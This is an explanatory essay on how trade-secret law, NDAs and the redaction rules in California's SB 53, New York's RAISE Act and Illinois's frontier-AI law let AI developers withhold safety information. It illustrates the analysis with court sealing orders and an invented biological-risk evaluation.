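# Trade secrecy and confidentiality law as a source of AI developers' information advantage

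## What secrecy law protects and how it limits outsiders' knowledge of AI

A trade secret is information that has economic value because competitors do not know it and that a company takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Trade-secret law lets the company sue anyone who wrongfully takes or reveals it. AI developers rely heavily on this law, which can cover a model's design, the data and methods used to train it and, in some cases, the way a developer tests it for dangerous abilities.

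Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the others do not. AI developers have this advantage over nearly everyone else. A developer knows how it trained a model, which safety tests it ran or skipped, and what went wrong before release. Regulators, academic researchers and customers have to rely on what the developer publishes and what they can learn by using the product. Some of this gap would exist under any legal system, because the developer built the model. The rest exists because the law lets developers withhold facts or penalises people who pass them on.

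Trade secret law was originally narrower. Courts in England and the United States first awarded damages for the misuse of trade secrets in the nineteenth century (Kilic 2024, *Into Uncharted Waters*), drawing on older wrongs such as breach of confidence. An influential American summary of the law from 1939 still described a trade secret as a process or device in continuous use in a business. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act of 1979, a model statute that 48 states have since adopted, extended the definition to almost any information whose secrecy has commercial value. In 1984 the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property under the Constitution, and in 2016 Congress gave their owners a right to sue in federal court. Hattingh (2025) points out in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that even the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular capability could qualify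 as a trade secret.

### Why developers prefer secrecy to patents and copyright

Copyright protects what human authors write, draw or compose. The most valuable part of an AI model is its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model produces. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) concludes that weights fail copyright's requirement of human authorship because a mathematical training process sets them. The Supreme Court left that requirement standing on March 2, 2026, when it declined to hear computer scientist Stephen Thaler's appeal over a picture that his AI system had made (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Thaler's case concerned an image, so it does not settle whether copyright can protect weights. Lawyers at Sidley Austin think copyright in weights unlikely and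 note that as of mid-2026 no US decision had squarely established it (Chambers, 2026, *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*). Copyright can cover the software that trains or runs a model, since people write it, but a rival who copied the software without the weights would not have the model.

Patents are also a poor fit for AI. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time in exchange for publishing the invention. Bare numbers, such as a model's weights, fall outside the categories that patent law covers, and US courts often treat claims about machine learning as abstract ideas, which nobody can patent. Musser argues that AI advances through better data curation, large spending on computing power, management techniques and technical know-how, and seldom through a single invention that an applicant could define. Knowing which training approaches failed may save a competitor months,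 but that knowledge would probably be hard to patent.

Even where a patent is available, a developer may prefer secrecy, for reasons the law professor Camilla Hrdy gives in *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025). Secrecy is easy to maintain when the model stays on the company's own servers, and it can outlast a patent. A patent application can become public within 18 months, and the patent might then be nearly worthless because its owner would struggle to detect infringement inside a rival's closed system. The US patent office has lately become more receptive to AI claims, according to the Sidley Austin lawyers in Chambers, but these reasons for choosing secrecy still apply.

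The filing figures fit this account, up to a point. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) gives counts of AI-related US patent applications in 2025 from the data firm IFI Claims:

| Company | US applications, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google | 671 |
| Microsoft | 585 |
| OpenAI | 27 |
| Anthropic | 7 |
| xAI | 0 |

WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, a survey by the United Nations' intellectual property agency, reports that OpenAI had a worldwide total of 35 patent filings in late 2025. Those filings cover product features such as code generation and image generation, not the underlying model designs. WIPO took this as a sign that OpenAI relies on trade secrets and on moving fast. But a large patent portfolio is not evidence of openness either, since Google files hundreds of patents and still keeps the weights of its leading Gemini models secret. Many developers patent selected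 techniques while keeping data, weights and know-how confidential.

When a developer keeps an invention as a trade secret instead of patenting it, outsiders get no public document describing it. That loss may be small, since patents rarely show whether a product is safe. The more important effect is on developers' incentives to disclose information. Trade secret protection, unlike a patent or copyright, ends once the information becomes public, so a company whose main assets are trade secrets has reason to resist even small disclosures.

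### What the law adds to a company's silence

Trade-secret law punishes wrongful taking, which the federal statute, as published on the US government's GovInfo site, calls misappropriation. The law doesn't require companies to keep quiet about their own affairs, and they don't need its permission to do so. Misappropriation includes acquiring a secret that one knows, or has reason to know, was obtained through improper means, as well as certain disclosures and uses without the owner's consent. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. The statute expressly excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering, which is working out how a product functions by studying it, so an owner has no claim under this statute against an outsider who discovers a fact honestly.

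A company with no duty to publish can withhold technical details about its models. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains exam scores, benchmark results and a long discussion of risks, but omits the model's size, the hardware, the computing power used in training, how the dataset was built and the training method. OpenAI attributed the omissions to the "competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said in an interview for Kahn's *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'* (2023) that the secrecy was mainly due to competition and that safety would become a more important reason as models grew more capable. OpenAI also planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition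 and safety against the scientific value of openness. No US statute required it to publish any of the missing details, and it did not have to invoke trade-secret law to withhold them.

Secrecy law widens the gap between what developers and outsiders know in cases where a company's own silence would not be enough, such as leaks. Many people inside a developer know things the company would rather keep secret, and some may want to tell a journalist, a regulator or a new employer. An employee who breaks a duty of secrecy to the company risks a lawsuit, and so may a recipient who knows where the information came from. The law works mostly by deterrence, and its effect is hard to observe because nobody can count the disclosures that people decided against.

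The law also exempts companies from some duties to disclose information. Kilic traces such exemptions to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which forbade government employees to reveal trade secrets that companies had submitted for product approval. For AI, the leading American example is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which requires companies that train the most capable general-purpose models to publish safety documents. Under section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code, a developer may redact these documents as necessary to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that California's public records law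 does not cover those reports, so citizens have no right to obtain them under that law.

Trade-secret law gives developers a reason to demand non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that forbid a party to reveal specified information. These agreements would bind their signers even without trade-secret law, but a company keeps its trade-secret protection only if it takes reasonable measures to preserve secrecy. Hrdy observes that courts give great weight to contractual restrictions when judging those measures. A developer that let outsiders see valuable information without a promise of confidentiality could lose its rights in that information. Its lawyers will therefore ask for an NDA even when the researchers on both sides would be content without one.

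Contracts can also restrict conduct that trade-secret law allows, most clearly reverse engineering. Hrdy's article on the subject, which Rutgers summarised when she joined its law faculty, describes how OpenAI and similar companies make users accept terms that limit it. A researcher who probes a model to learn how it works may comply with the trade-secret statute but still breach the terms of use.

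Four channels carry most of these effects to the people who oversee or study AI:

- Redactions remove passages from safety documents that a statute requires a developer to publish.
- Agreements with outside evaluators, who test models at a developer's invitation, can restrict what the evaluators publish about their findings.
- Agreements with government testing bodies can let officials examine a model while limiting what they tell the public or other agencies.
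- Employment and severance agreements can bind the people who know the most, sometimes long after they have left.

### Would the fact come out without the protection?

A secrecy claim often mixes legal protection with ordinary unwillingness to disclose. To separate the two, one can ask whether a particular fact would reach outsiders if the law stopped protecting it. The answer depends on which protection is removed, since a statute, a contract and an exemption may all cover the same fact.

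OpenAI's decision not to publish how much computing power it used to train GPT-4 was mostly its own choice. If Congress had abolished trade-secret law in early 2023, OpenAI could still have left the figure out of its report. Employees who knew the figure would have faced less legal risk in repeating it, but any confidentiality agreements they had signed would still have bound them. Only a duty to publish would have forced OpenAI to disclose it.

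A redacted paragraph in a safety document under SB 53 is a different case, because the duty to publish already exists and the trade-secret exemption may be the only reason readers can't see the paragraph. Without the exemption, the developer would have to publish it unless another ground, such as cybersecurity, justified the redaction. However, developers write their own safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and Hattingh notes that they have considerable freedom over what to include. A developer that expected to lose the right to redact might write a vaguer document.

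With evaluators, it is worth asking separately whether the law holds back facts they already know and whether it holds back facts they hope to obtain. If a court voided the NDA between a developer and a testing organisation, the testers could publish everything they had already learned, so the law was plainly what held those findings back. But the developer might then refuse to let the next testers in, or might show them less. Confidentiality can be a condition of access, so a rule that abolishes it may leave outsiders knowing less than before.

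Developers would keep some knowledge to themselves under any rule. An experienced engineer's sense of when a training run is going wrong, for example, may not be written down anywhere, and no change to secrecy law would give it to a regulator. How much of the overall information gap is due to the law is an empirical question that these examples cannot settle.

### Who should define safe practice?

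The question matters because one argument for letting developers set their own safety standards is that they know the most about their models. This argument has considerable merit. A regulator who has never seen how a developer tests for dangerous abilities may require the wrong test, or write a rule that is obsolete by the time it takes effect. Disclosure can also cause harm. Musser describes how competitors can use a model's outputs to train a cheaper copy (distillation), and how even general information about data collection can help an attacker plant corrupted material where a developer will gather it. Keeping such details secret may therefore protect users as well as the developer's revenue.

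Critics reply that the law creates part of this information advantage, and that legislatures can change that law. Kilic argues that trade-secret claims have become easier to assert and harder to dispute, and that trade-secret law lacks the limits and exceptions usual in other kinds of intellectual property. She wants public-interest exceptions. The Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief defending a California law on the disclosure of training data. Stephany Kim of the institute objects that AI companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know" about their systems.

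The critics are right on one point. Developers' superior knowledge is a good reason to consult them, but a poor reason to let them decide what everyone else may learn, because the less they disclose, the stronger their claim to special expertise becomes. However, this argument applies only to secrecy that the law helps create. Where a developer withholds information because nothing requires disclosure, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, a narrower trade-secret rule would change little until a legislature also imposed a duty to disclose.

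## Testing whether AI safety information is a trade secret

Information is a trade secret only if it is actually secret, the company has taken reasonable measures to protect it, and it has economic value because it is secret. Labelling it a trade secret is not enough. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in federal courts in the western United States, starts with secrecy. This order is sensible because a claim over something competitors already know fails without any need to assess its economic value.

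### Secrecy, protection and value

Federal law, in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), protects information as a trade secret only if it is not generally known to, or readily ascertainable by, "another person who can obtain economic value" from it. Until 2016 the statute referred to "the public" instead, so a claim can now fail even if the public doesn't know the information. The official comments to the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (1985) give the example of a method of casting metal that is unknown to the public but well known to foundries, and so is not a trade secret. Likewise, a developer cannot claim a testing technique that its main competitors already use, even if legislators and journalists are unfamiliar with it.

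Large developers can usually meet the requirement to take reasonable measures to protect secrecy. Measures listed in the comments to the Uniform Act include telling employees that a secret exists, limiting access to people who need it and controlling entry to a plant. Owners don't have to take extreme or very expensive precautions against spying. They may also share a secret under controls, so a developer that shows test results to an outside evaluator under an NDA keeps its trade secret claim.

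The value element, which requires that information be valuable because it is secret, matters most for safety information. Hrdy argues that courts should check this requirement far more consistently than they do, and she sorts weak claims into failures of amount, causation, type and timing. Causation is the easiest to overlook. For example, a developer's reputation for safety is very valuable, but its value doesn't depend on rivals being unaware of it.

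Because the law permits independent discovery and reverse engineering, an owner who satisfies all three elements still has no monopoly on the information. Two developers who separately invent the same test can each hold it as a trade secret. Protection also depends on how difficult the information is to reverse engineer. The Uniform Act's introductory note cites a case in which a camera's maker had no remedy because a buyer could have discovered the camera's workings in several days. If reverse engineering is long and expensive, the information can remain secret, and anyone who completes it may acquire a trade secret of their own.

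A researcher who measures a released AI model's knowledge of virology by questioning it has not misappropriated a trade secret, even if the developer keeps the same measurements confidential. If anyone could repeat the measurements in an afternoon, the developer's own figures are probably too easy to obtain to qualify.

### Where American and European law give different answers

Article 39 of the TRIPS Agreement, the WTO treaty on intellectual property, sets the minimum protection that member states must provide. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the Trade Secrets Directive, follows the treaty's definition word for word, as WIPO notes. The definition's three elements are close enough to the American ones that most claims would have the same outcome in the EU and the United States.

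Embarrassing information is a possible exception. In American law, the value of information depends on what other people could gain from it. Under Recital 14 of the directive, part of its explanatory preamble, information has commercial value if its unlawful disclosure is likely to harm the holder's business or financial interests, strategic position or ability to compete. A bad safety result meets this test more easily than the American one. However, a recital guides the reading of a directive's articles and cannot override them, and under this one the holder should also have a legitimate interest in confidentiality.

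The directive also gives contracts more power to restrict reverse engineering. It lets people study and test a product only if they have no valid duty to limit what information they acquire, and recital 16 confirms that a contract can impose such a duty unless other law forbids it. A European researcher who probes a model in breach of its terms of use might therefore face a trade-secret claim. In the United States, the developer would more naturally sue for breach of contract.

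Article 5 of the directive requires courts to dismiss a claim against someone who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest. The American definition contains no such exception, although separate rules protect some whistleblowers. TRIPS has an exception for disclosures necessary to protect the public, but it covers only test data that companies submit to get drugs or agricultural chemicals approved, not AI tests.

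### Which AI information qualifies

Applied to the main kinds of AI information, the elements give roughly these results:

| Information | Strength of the claim | What usually decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Strong, unless the developer has released them | A rival that has the weights has the model |
| Architecture | Strong for unpublished details, weak for the general design | How much appears in published research |
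| Training data | Strong for the exact mixture and filtering, weak for a summary | Whether a rival could copy the recipe |
| Computing power | Unsettled for current figures, weak for old totals | Age and precision |
| System prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) | Unsettled | How easily users can extract them |
| Test methods | Strong for new techniques, weak for standard ones | Whether rivals already use them |
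| Test results | Strong if they show how to build a better model, weak for a bare safety conclusion | What a rival could do with them |
| Incident records | Weak for what happened, stronger for the technical cause and the fix | Who else knows, and what a rival could learn |
| Knowledge of what failed | Strong if specific and costly to learn | Whether a rival would save time or money |

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright suit that authors brought over the use of their books to train Anthropic's Claude models, offers evidence of how a judge sorts such information. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026) rules, passage by passage, on what Anthropic could keep out of the public court file. The judge's remarks about what competitors could use bear directly on the value element, but the order does not decide whether any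 of the information is a trade secret. To seal most filings, a party must show compelling reasons, which the judge weighs against the public's interest in understanding the case. A judge applying that test can therefore seal ordinary business information or refuse to seal a genuine trade secret.

Many of the rulings turned on how old and how precise the information was. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín refused to seal the total number of words used in training, old computing costs and old user counts, because the figures were out of date and relevant to the dispute. She did seal detailed breakdowns of the training data. She found that the data mixture for Claude 1, an early model, had competitive value even if Anthropic had since changed it, because a rival could still learn from it. But she made public one column of percentages and the labels for books and academic texts. Elsewhere she often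 sealed the numbers in a passage and made the surrounding words public, an approach that would suit many safety reports.

General information is also harder to claim as a trade secret. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) explains that "nuts and bolts" details are easier to claim because a competitor can copy them directly. A developer with a clever method for filtering data can admit that it filters data without revealing the method. Some safety tests may be exceptions. In his earlier article, Hattingh imagines a new and highly efficient testing procedure that a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise alone, so that even a short description would destroy the secret. A developer that relies on this argument should have to explain why its procedure is so easy to reconstruct.

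Developers may also worry that describing their tests or safeguards would help attackers. A developer with this security concern should justify it separately from any trade-secret claim, because a trade-secret label doesn't show a reviewer how an attacker would use the information. The Volokh Conspiracy (2024), a legal blog, reproduced part of an order on Meta's request to seal material about how it moderates content. Meta argued both that malicious users could evade its methods and that competitors could copy them. The court found that Meta had not justified sealing passages of a summary-judgment motion, a request to decide the case without trial.

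It is harder to determine whether system prompts qualify as trade secrets. A user can sometimes get a model to repeat its instructions, which suggests that they are easy to discover. But if the user had to trick the model, a developer could argue that this was misrepresentation, which is an improper means of acquiring a secret. The statutory definitions do not specify whether misrepresentation includes deceiving a machine.

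The case for protecting knowledge of what failed is stronger. The Uniform Act's comments say that lengthy and expensive research proving that a process will not work could be of great value to a competitor. But a competitor must still be able to learn something from the information. In *Bartz*, Anthropic tried to withhold a write-up on book data in which an employee had said, "I'm not sure there's anything actionable here." The judge doubted that the write-up amounted even to negative know-how and ordered its release.

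### Whether a bad result is valuable because rivals don't know it

If a test shows that a model is dangerous, the developer would pay to keep the result quiet, so the secret has value in the everyday sense. The legal difficulty is that this value may depend entirely on customers and regulators not knowing the result, while competitors would learn nothing they could use in their own products.

The American definitions favour disclosure here because they tie value to people who could profit from the information, and a regulator does not profit from learning that a model is unsafe. *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* (Graves and Katyal, 2021) criticises companies for increasingly treating a wish to avoid reputational harm as if it were intellectual property. It describes companies that gave the US Department of Labor aggregate employee injury figures and then claimed confidentiality when journalists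 asked for them. A log of harmful incidents involving an AI model would raise much the same problem. Morten, a law professor at New York University, also objects on economic grounds that buyers cannot judge a technology's worth if secrecy hides its safety and reliability.

A developer could reasonably reply that the federal statute refers to "another person", not "a competitor". A business customer that learned of a dangerous flaw could avoid an expensive purchase, and a rival could quote the bad score in its advertising, so both would gain economically from disclosure. But under this reading, any serious defect in any product could be a trade secret, since customers would always save money by knowing about it and rivals would always gain sales. The reading is also hard to reconcile with a body of law meant to stop competitors from taking the benefit of someone else's work.

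The developer has a stronger trade secret claim if the result contains a technical lesson. A finding that a particular safeguard failed against a particular attack may spare a rival months of work. The finding is also embarrassing, but it is still valuable to competitors.

Judges have dealt with embarrassing facts mostly in disputes over court records. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another copyright suit over AI training, the US District Court for the Northern District of California called Meta's sealing request "preposterous" and concluded that its purpose was to avoid negative publicity (*Order re Meta's Sealing Requests*, 2025). One document that Meta wanted to hide contained an employee's warning that media coverage of Meta's use of a pirated dataset could weaken its negotiating position with regulators. The same court's *Apple Inc. v. Rivos, Inc* (2024) repeats the general rule, from a 2006 appeals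 court decision, that embarrassment, incrimination or exposure to further litigation does not by itself justify sealing.

The *Bartz* rulings apply that rule to technical material about AI. Anthropic had redacted parts of a study of duplicated training text, including figures on how well models memorise that text. The judge found that some of these redactions hid little except "points of embarrassment" or weaknesses in Anthropic's legal arguments. She also doubted that the redactions in a declaration by one of its experts would confound competitors, and thought they would confound only lay readers. Her remark offers a good test of whether a bad safety result is a trade secret, although she made it while deciding what the public could read in a lawsuit.

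The case of Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed in scandal, shows how a broad view of value can be used to defend concealment. *The Dropout Trade Secrets in Pop Culture* (Crowell & Moring, 2022) recounts founder Elizabeth Holmes's testimony that she had concealed the company's use of commercial testing devices because its alterations to them were trade secrets. Prosecutors urged the jury to reject the idea that trade secrets allowed her to make false statements. The alterations may well have qualified as trade secrets, but the company's reliance on other companies' machines was a separate fact that investors needed to know.

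Some scholars doubt that the value element can sort information this way. *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* (Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan, 2025) argues that the elements show only that a company values its secret, and that a company may value secret evidence of wrongdoing more than harmless data. The paradox is that a court often cannot tell whether a secret is harmful until someone has examined it, but disclosing it widely for that purpose would destroy the secret. The paper accepts that a judge or agency can examine the secret in confidence, but notes that either may lack the resources to analyze it properly.

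This is a serious practical problem, though a smaller one for a bare conclusion than for a technical file. A reviewer can ask what a competitor could do with a hidden conclusion without knowing whether it is good or bad. If the competitor could only use it to advertise against the developer, the trade secret claim is weak under American law. None of these rulings decides whether an AI safety result is a trade secret, and the European recital leaves developers more room to argue that it is.

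### An invented example: the biological-weapon test

Larkfield, an imaginary frontier developer, wants to know whether its new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. It recruits 60 adults with no laboratory training. Half get the internet and the model with its safeguards switched off, and the other half get only the internet. Each person spends two days planning how to produce a harmless stand-in for a dangerous pathogen, and each plan is scored out of 100.

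Specialists mark a sample of the plans. A grading program that Larkfield spent eight months developing marks the rest, at a tenth of the usual cost. Participants with the model score 58 on average, compared with 34 for those without it. Larkfield's safety framework treats a gap of more than 15 points as serious help to a novice, so the company concludes that the model has crossed its threshold and needs extra safeguards before release. Only staff who need the information and one outside evaluator under an NDA have access to it. Rivals have already published trials that compare novices with and without a model. In its public safety report, Larkfield replaces the entire account with the words "redacted: trade secret".

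Larkfield's trade secret claim fails for the basic design of its method, which rivals already know. The claim is stronger for the grading program, because nobody outside knows how it works, Larkfield guards it, and a rival that learned the technique could save months of work. Larkfield can withhold the technique and still disclose that it used automated grading and how closely the program's marks matched those of the specialists. The tasks and marking guide might help someone plan an attack, but that would be a public-safety ground for redaction, which Larkfield did not claim.

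The scores of 58 and 34 are the hardest item to classify. They are in fact secret, because the trial was expensive and the released model will have its safeguards switched on, so outsiders cannot easily reproduce them. But they have little value. A rival might compare them with its own model's scores but could not use them to train anything, and they will matter less once Larkfield releases a successor. A cautious reviewer could follow the approach in *Bartz* and let Larkfield withhold the exact scores while disclosing that the gap exceeded 15 points.

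Under American law, Larkfield has a weak claim that the model's crossing of the threshold is a trade secret. If the crossing is disclosed, customers may hesitate and regulators may ask questions, but competitors learn only that a capable model knows a lot of biology, which they could guess from the product. In Europe, Larkfield could cite the harm to its business, but it would then have to defend its interest in hiding the result as legitimate.

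If Larkfield's file also recorded that removing virology papers from the training data did not lower the score, the trade-secret claim for that result would be strong. The result would also be bad news about safety, but a competitor who learned of it could cancel its own plans for the same costly experiment. The claim would be strong even though the public may have good reason to want the information.

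### How claims go wrong

Trade secret claims are often too vague. A claim to "our safety evaluation methodology" covers published techniques as well as secret ones, and nobody can test it until the developer separates them. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that xAI failed to win an early order against a California disclosure law partly because it described its secrets too abstractly. The federal court in northern California has a rule that would work equally well for safety reports. A party must list each passage it wants to hide, then state the interest at stake, the injury disclosure would cause and why a smaller redaction would not be enough.

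Prior publication can immediately defeat a trade secret claim, so a reviewer should check the developer's earlier safety reports, research papers, talks and advertising before considering whether the information is valuable. Publication by others also counts. Anthropic tried to seal a passage of product lessons that, according to the document itself, included tips from rivals, and the judge did not believe that only Anthropic had learned them. Developers sometimes answer that the secret lies in a combination of public parts. The law allows this, since the federal definition includes compilations and the European one covers the "precise configuration" of known components, but the developer must show that the combination itself is unknown and valuable. Graves and Katyal list the combination argument among those that courts should challenge.

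A secrecy claim over a whole document usually covers some information that qualifies as a trade secret and some that doesn't. Anthropic redacted much of an ablation study, an experiment that removes one ingredient from training to see what changes. The judge sealed the graphs on two of the study's pages but unsealed the remaining text on them, after finding that the redactions covered matters at issue in the lawsuit as well as commercial information. She also refused to search overbroad redactions for secrets that Anthropic had not pointed out. But she sealed several pages of another document in full, even though the redactions were somewhat too broad, because those pages mattered less to the public and more to rivals. Larkfield takes the same risk with its one-line redaction and could lose protection for the grading program, the part of the test with the best claim to secrecy.

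## Checking redactions in safety reports required by US law

Three US states have begun to regulate documents like Larkfield's public report, in which the words "redacted: trade secret" replace an entire biological-weapon test. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois law, passed in 2026, requires safety frameworks and audits from January 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report, groups the three as oversight built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Each law lets a developer black out parts of its safety documents, and none gives state officials an express right to read the redacted text.

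### What developers must publish and what they may redact

The laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how they set danger thresholds, use outside testers, secure unreleased weights and respond to incidents. When they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

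The answers in this table come from the statutory texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Question | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may a developer redact? | Published frameworks and transparency reports | Same | Same, plus the audit report |
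| On what grounds? | Its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other law | Same | Same |
| What must it print? | The character and justification of the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy permits | Same | Same |
| How long must it keep the full text? | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years; for the audit report, as long as a model is deployed plus 5 years |
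| Who may demand the full text? | Nobody named | Nobody named | The outside auditor |
| Who can contest a redaction? | No set procedure; the attorney general can sue | Same | Same |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

The grounds for redaction are broad, but a redaction must be "necessary" to protect one of the interests they cover. This looks like an objective standard, because all three laws excuse misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith but have no such excuse for redactions. A developer that sincerely but wrongly thought it had to hide a passage could be in breach. The requirement also limits how much a developer can remove. If deleting one number would protect the secret, deleting the whole page isn't necessary.

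The printed justification must give the ground for a redaction and describe its character, meaning the kind of information removed. Larkfield's label, "trade secret", gives only the ground. Larkfield could have written that it had removed two pages about an unpublished grading program that a competitor could copy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) summarises the New York rule as a duty to explain redactions "where possible". It may not be possible for a developer that has found an unpatched security flaw to describe the redacted passage without pointing attackers towards the flaw. Trade secrets seldom create that problem, because a developer can usually name the type of information without revealing any of it.

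Developers may have difficulty justifying redactions of other companies' secrets. The statutes protect "the frontier developer's trade secrets", but much of a safety report may rest on tests or data licensed from someone else. Martinez, in an article for the *American University Business Law Review*, warns that SB 53 could force developers to choose between complying with the statute and honoring their NDAs. A developer could redact such secrets on the ground of complying with other law, since trade-secret law itself restricts disclosing them. That ground is weaker when an NDA covers information too ordinary to be a trade secret, because a private contract is not a federal or state law.

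### Who can check the hidden text

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue for a penalty if a large developer fails to publish "a compliant document". A report with unnecessary redactions is arguably not compliant, and after suing, the attorney general could ask the court to order the developer to produce the full text. But the attorney general would have to decide whether to sue before reading that text. The attorney general may be able to use investigative powers from other laws, which SB 53 leaves intact. Nobody else can seek the penalty, and the New York and Illinois laws expressly create no right for private citizens to sue.

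The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2 percent of $500 million, the annual revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The statutes don't specify whether ten unjustified redactions in one report are one violation or ten. Smaller frontier developers have to follow the same redaction rule, but the penalty clauses don't apply to them.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outsider to see the full text. Each year, a large developer must hire an independent auditor and show it everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and keep what it sees confidential, and can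 forbid it to copy documents or take notes.

The audit should cover redactions, because the auditor has to assess compliance with the section of the act that contains the redaction rule. An unnecessary redaction deviates from the act's requirements, and the auditor must describe any material deviation. This is potentially the most useful check in the three laws, although the auditor doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe.

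The audit's weak point is that the developer, not the auditor, publishes the report, with redactions. The state agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted version, as DLA Piper (2026) explains, and the developer may keep the redactions even if they ask for access. Oddly, the act exempts any unredacted audit report that officials hold from public-records requests, although it gives them no way to obtain one. An auditor who disagrees with a redaction should therefore describe the disagreement in terms general enough that the developer has no legitimate reason to hide them. For example, the auditor could write "the developer withheld whether the model crossed its own threshold, and we found no competitive reason for this" without revealing a trade secret.

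California officials can read a developer's explanation of a redaction, but SB 53 gives them no express power to compare it with the redacted text. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. This description overstates the government's power to verify redacted passages.

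Giving the state the full text creates another copy that could leak, and a description of how a company guards its weights would be valuable to a thief. An emergency-management agency may also lack the staff to judge whether a training technique is commercially valuable. But these laws already require developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and those summaries may be at least as sensitive. It is hard to see why officials can be trusted with them but not with the text redacted from a public report. Giving an auditor access is a reasonable compromise if officials can learn what the auditor concluded.

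### How the right to redact lost its counterweight

Legislators proposed publishing redacted safety documents before Anthropic made the best-known company proposal for it. SB 1047, the California bill of 2023–24 that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, according to LegiPlex's summary. New York's legislature passed the first version of RAISE, which listed permitted redactions, in June 2025. Anthropic proposed its system of disclosure with redactions in July. That same month, state senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 into a transparency measure, and the press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits a working group convened by the governor.

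The early New York texts let developers redact what they published but gave officials the right to see more than the public. The version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that passed in June required developers to show their safety protocol to the attorney general or the state's homeland security division on request. Developers could redact from that copy only what federal law required them to, so the state could see trade secrets that were left out of the public version.

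The governor signed that version in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments replaced the whole article with one modelled on SB 53 and removed most of the provisions that would have let New York check a redaction. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* presents the change as alignment between the two states, and it does simplify compliance for companies subject to both laws.

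| Provision | Early 2025 bill | Passed June 2025 | Amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual outside audit with unredacted access | Yes | No | No |
| Officials can see trade secrets in the safety protocol on request | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developer must keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban on misleading omissions as well as statements | Yes, if knowing | Yes, if knowing | Statements only |
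| Maximum penalty for disclosure violations | $10 million, then $30 million | Same | $1 million, then $3 million |

An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill included the audit requirement, but the legislature dropped it before passing the bill, ahead of the governor's amendments. That print would have let officials read the auditor's report with only the redactions that federal law required. Illinois later adopted much of this audit procedure but let developers keep their trade-secret redactions in the state's copy.

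The March 2026 text is stricter in one respect. The older text banned only knowingly false or misleading statements. Under the new text, a developer that makes a materially misleading statement escapes liability only if it acted reasonably and in good faith, so carelessness may be enough for a violation.

New York could restore some access without another statute. The new office within the state's financial regulator that will enforce RAISE can make rules, and the act specifically mentions rules requiring developers to send the office their frameworks. The right to redact applies when a developer "publishes documents", so it would seem not to cover a rule requiring developers to submit the full framework confidentially. A developer would probably object that the legislature had just removed a similar power.

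### When leaving something out is easier than redacting it

A developer that redacts a passage from its public report has to mark the redaction, explain it and keep the original for five years. None of these duties applies if the developer never writes the passage into the report. Developers who want to avoid questions therefore have an incentive to publish a short report with no redactions, which may be less informative than a report with several.

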